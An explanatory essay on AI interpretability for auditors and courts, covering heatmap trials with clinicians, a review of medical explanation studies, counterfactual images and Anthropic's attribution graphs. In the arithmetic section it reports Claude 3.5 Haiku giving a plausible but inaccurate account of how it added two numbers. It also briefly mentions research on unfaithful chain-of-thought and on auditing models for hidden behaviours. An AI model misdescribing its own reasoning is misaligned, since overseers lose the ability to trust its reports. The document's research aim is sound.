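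Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. A warning might have helped, although in the dog breed experiment, warning people about shortcuts made no difference to those who saw heatmaps. The clinicians were also asked to diagnose patients, not to evaluate the model. An auditor who was looking for faults and repeatedly saw bones highlighted would have a better chance of working out what was wrong.

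Two other studies of medical staff had similar results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so a faulty heatmap method can't account for the result. In the other study, Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to an explanation when the advice was unsafe.

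### What heatmaps add for a specialist

If a model is usually right, its prediction may already provide most of the benefit. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) tested this with 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct answer for every five neurosurgeons. When a heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change their mind, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

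More detail can even make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a model that diagnoses breast cancer, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. The clinicians were most accurate with the simplest explanation.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each assessed 65 images unaided, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both an estimate and an explanation. The explanations were similar images from the training data with heatmaps on them, so they offered more than an ordinary heatmap.

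The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 with the explanations, though the second drop could be due to chance. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others less. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, another went from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it every time in both stages.

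Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Those who later said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved. But with only ten participants, this pattern is weak evidence, and the study was unlikely to detect any but a very strong predictor. Even so, a regulator can't assume that experienced staff will use explanations well.

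Participants would have been most accurate if they had copied the model, which had an average error of 9.4 days. Agreeing more closely with it therefore usually improved their estimates, whereas in the trial with biased models, closer agreement was often a mistake. The explanations made participants slightly more confident in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

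### How much the medical trials can prove

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which medical staff evaluated explanations of models that analyse medical images. They rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These add up to 52, so they seem to have made a small counting error. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high risk.

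They also counted how many studies measured each outcome directly and how many of those reported a positive effect:

| Outcome | Measured directly | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Preference for a type of explanation | 18 | 14 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

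Only the last row comes close to what an audit needs. It contains just six studies, two of which found that explanations were harmful. Of the eight studies with a low risk of bias, only the one on breast cancer is in that row. The top five rows alone suggest that explanations work, but "positive" in the second row means that people trusted the model more, whether or not they should have.

Even those six mostly tested whether people resist a wrong answer about a particular patient. An auditor has to find out whether the model has a systematic fault. These questions differ because a sound model sometimes gives wrong answers, and a model that relies on a hospital's lettering may give right ones for years. Of the trials described here, people judged the model itself only in the husky study and the one with dog breeds, and neither used professional auditors.

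Many trials can't measure fault detection because their participants never see a fault. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance. In such a trial, any explanation that persuades people to agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy.

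Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. In one of the eight best studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations. If 90% of a company's customers say in a survey that its heatmaps are clear, the company has measured whether they like the heatmaps, not whether they understand them.

The review omits the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which had 457 participants, more than half as many as the 861 in all 51 included studies combined. Including it would have strengthened the review's conclusion that heatmaps often improve people's opinion of a model without making their decisions safer. The reviewers also relied on an AI model for much of the screening and data extraction, though they checked the studies they included.

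### Counterfactual images

One alternative is to show people a picture edited so that the model changes its answer. For the wolf program, this might be the same photograph with grass instead of snow. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see either such edited medical images or heatmaps made with LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. People who saw the edited images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw either kind of heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues consider this the most rigorous study in their review.

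The result makes sense because an edited image can show what the model responds to as well as where it is. If a heatmap highlights a dog's fur, the viewer can't tell whether the colour or the texture mattered, but an image with only the colour changed would show which. Edited images would also reveal when the model relies on a blurred background, which heatmaps miss.

But the study again measured mostly liking and trust, so it doesn't show that edited images help people detect faults. Another model usually has to generate these images, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that they may be implausible or medically meaningless. The model might also change several things at once, such as the lettering and the lungs, and then nobody could tell which change mattered. An auditor who edits the picture by hand can avoid this by changing one thing at a time.

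Only two of the six safety studies, both by Cabitza and colleagues, reported an improvement, and both gave people something to compare. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both trials are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that people think harder about a prediction when they also see a reason to doubt it.

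### From older classifiers to current systems

Most of the lay trials described here, including Alqaraawi and colleagues', used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and choose from a fixed list of labels. Many current systems use transformers, and some can answer open-ended questions about a picture in ordinary language. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, note that most research on explanations still concerns convolutional networks. Their own heatmaps are labelled with what they highlight, such as "yellow beak", but don't yet work for transformers.

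They also tested their explanations on 58 people, who looked at a highlighted part of a photograph and picked the matching concept from five options. Participants were right 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two older methods. This is encouraging because an auditor has to recognise what a heatmap highlights before deciding whether it is a bad reason for an answer, but participants were not asked to make that decision.

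The exact scores from the older trials are a poor guide to current systems. A figure like 60.7% depends on the network, the heatmap method and the photographs, and a better method could raise it. The tendency to go along with a model's answer is more likely to carry over, because it appeared with several kinds of model and explanation, and among clinicians as well as lay people. It may also be more dangerous with a better model. Chu and colleagues describe a model that is right 98% of the time but makes large errors in the other 2%. People who use it will rarely see it fail, so they will have little reason to check its answers and little practice at spotting the bad ones.

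Participants in these trials worked quickly. Those who saw sound heatmaps in the age experiment spent about six seconds on each photograph, and the Grad-CAM studies in HIVE took seven minutes on average. An auditor could spend weeks on one model, look at thousands of heatmaps and ask colleagues for a second opinion. The trials probably underestimate what such an auditor could find, but they don't show by how much.

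A regulator could test whether heatmaps help its own staff find faulty models. This need not be expensive. One of the studies in HIVE cost $70 for 50 participants, although designing it took much more time and expertise. The regulator would need 20 models of the type it audits, and a coin toss would decide whether a technician trains each one to rely on a shortcut. Staff would look at each model's answers and heatmaps and decide whether it was sound. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A second group would see the answers without the heatmaps, because staff might find the faulty models just as well from the answers alone.

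## Diagrams of a language model's internal steps

The models in those trials gave one short answer, such as a bird's species or a person's age. A chatbot writes a long answer one token at a time, and chooses each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. A heatmap over words explains the choice of only one token, so an answer of 300 tokens would need 300 heatmaps, and many of the later ones would highlight words the chatbot itself had written.

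A heatmap also can't highlight a word that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap might highlight "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but it could look the same whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for showing a language model's intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token of its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku. Each graph covers only one token and one prompt, so a long answer would need many graphs.

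### Drawing an attribution graph

A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, small units that process the information at each token. The researchers thought neurons were hard to read because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so they built a more readable stand-in:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. The training penalised errors and also penalised using many units at once, which encourages each unit to represent one recognisable thing. The researchers call these units features, though unlike the features of the wolf program they are inside the network. The stand-in for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active at a typical token.
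2. They entered a prompt and listed the active features. Where the stand-in's output differed from the real model's, they added corrections ("error nodes"), which nobody can interpret. They copied the attention patterns from the real model without explaining them.
3. They named the features by reading passages of text that activated each one.
4. They calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and the output, and drew these effects as links.
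5. They pruned the features and links that had little influence on the output.
6. They suppressed features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

The strength of a link is a simple product:

link = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

Suppose the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2.0 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the input of "Texas". If a "state" feature adds 0.3 and an error node adds 0.1, the total input is 1.6, and "Dallas" supplies 75% of it. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the answer "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. A feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the answer, and pruning removes the features with the least influence.

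For the real prompt, the graph contained a step from Dallas to Texas and a second step that combined Texas with "capital" to reach Austin, as well as a more direct route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

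### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, and the graph shows parallel routes to the answer. One route estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". Another uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the sum's size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers, but the tests support the idea of separate routes.

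Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph showed the same parallel routes as before. Haiku's account was plausible but apparently didn't describe what it had done. The researchers think this is because the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately. An official who asks a chatbot why it recommended rejecting an application could also get a plausible account of steps it never took.

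One sum doesn't show how often this happens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) extends the idea to longer reasoning. It makes a compact graph for each sentence from selected tokens, so that researchers can compare what a model writes with its internal steps.

### How often the method works

Without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' best stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so the stand-in might do better on text with many easily predicted words. With the corrections, it matches the model's output exactly on the prompt in question. This match is built in, so it doesn't show that the steps are right.

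Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. A judge should assume that a company submitting a diagram has also picked a success, and ask how many others it drew.

Some of the failures concern things a regulator would want to know. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature had marked B as the correct answer. It didn't show why the feature had marked B, because that depended on the attention layers. In another case, the model refused a request, written in garbled letters, for malicious software. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

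Suppression tests are an important safeguard, but they are coarse. The researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, and chose the range of layers where this had the greatest effect. Their predictions were reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later, but much less accurate for effects many layers later.

### Naming, grouping and pruning

Researchers have to use judgement to turn the calculations into a diagram that people can read. Ameisen and colleagues generally found that people chose more reliable names for features than automatic methods did, but people made mistakes too. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had misnamed many features, for example by mistaking one that detects "6 plus 9" for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't check features this way for loan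 applications, because nobody can list every possible application.

Suppose a feature in a lender's model responds to certain street names. The lender might call it "address", while a rejected applicant's expert might call it "immigrant neighbourhood". The same passages of text could support both names, but a judge would draw very different conclusions from each name.

The researchers also grouped features by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered there. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a model that handles both images and text, still relies on human experts to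 derive the final diagram.

Pruning requires a decision about how much to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the important input in the graph comes from features still in it. A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236 but leaves out a good deal more of the calculation.

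The published diagrams are simpler still, with a handful of labelled boxes. The researchers deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these boxes explain, because they had left out parts that were necessary but "boring". Omitting that measurement is reasonable in a research paper but would be a serious gap in court, because the simple diagram is the one a judge would be most likely to see.

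### Whether another team would draw the same diagram

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for graphing the internal steps of models whose weights are public. People can also make these graphs on a website, Neuronpedia, without their own computing equipment. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added another public software library. Outsiders can't use these tools on Claude because the tools require a model's weights, and Claude's aren't public.

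In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a review of this work. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models, though their graphs also had gaps and parts they couldn't interpret.

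*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the company Goodfire, tests the method on a task that other researchers had already explained. The model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to choose a later year. The earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years after the starting year. Goodfire found features that favour large numbers, but the effect of the most influential one did not clearly depend on the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. The two teams roughly agreed on what the model does but not on which parts do it. This may be partly because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier team used many.

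Researchers have a similar disagreement about how models add. According to the joint review, another team found evidence that models arrange numbers in a helix and add them with a form of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show memorised tables. The reviewers suspect that the stand-in breaks up the helix. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same method, and they may well be right. But a judge could not tell from the two diagrams whether they describe the same method.

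No published study seems to have had separate teams draw diagrams for the same model and prompt without seeing each other's work. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether a diagram depends on who drew it.

A convincing diagram could also be entirely spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of a response to emotions, using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests it ran. Méloux and colleagues say several methods for explaining AI models, including some closely related to Anthropic's stand-in, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain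 it is. An examiner could test attribution graphs this way by including some from a randomised model, without telling the experts which, and checking whether they name the features in those graphs just as confidently.

### Reading neurons directly

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) suggests that researchers may not need the stand-in. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing".

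In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activity in most of its neurons, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a description could pass this test and still miss a distinction that matters in a legal case.

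Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and it added "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention the name, so a neuron can be mislabeled even when it has a clear function.

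If these results hold up, two teams could at least start from the same parts, since neurons belong to the model, while a stand-in's features depend on its training. The teams would still have to name, group and prune the neurons, and there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A diagram of one narrow task could be much smaller. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

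Neurons may already be useful to expert auditors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified open models, a task much like the auditing game with the hidden objective. One approach was to compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so a regulator would need the weights of both versions to use it.

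### A diagram in front of a judge

If a model's weights are private, the diagram would come from the company or from experts it had given access, and a judge could not easily check it without help. Lindsey and colleagues say their interactive tool takes time to learn and that even the full graphs simplify the model. There seems to be no published study of whether lay readers can understand an attribution graph or use one to find a fault, and the trials of heatmaps are a reason not to assume they can.

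A diagram could still give a court something to investigate that a heatmap would miss. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what other symptom to check for. The diagram showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's answer changed from eyesight to appetite. A doctor with no training in machine learning could judge whether it was reasonable to suspect pre-eclampsia, provided the features were labelled correctly.

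A judge who receives such a diagram could ask for the full graph, the passages on which each feature's name is based, and the number of graphs the company drew before choosing this one. An independent expert could name the features without seeing the company's names, then suppress the features whose names are disputed, along with random features for comparison. In the lender's case, the applicant's lawyer could also resubmit the application with only the street name changed, but would have to submit both versions many times, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.
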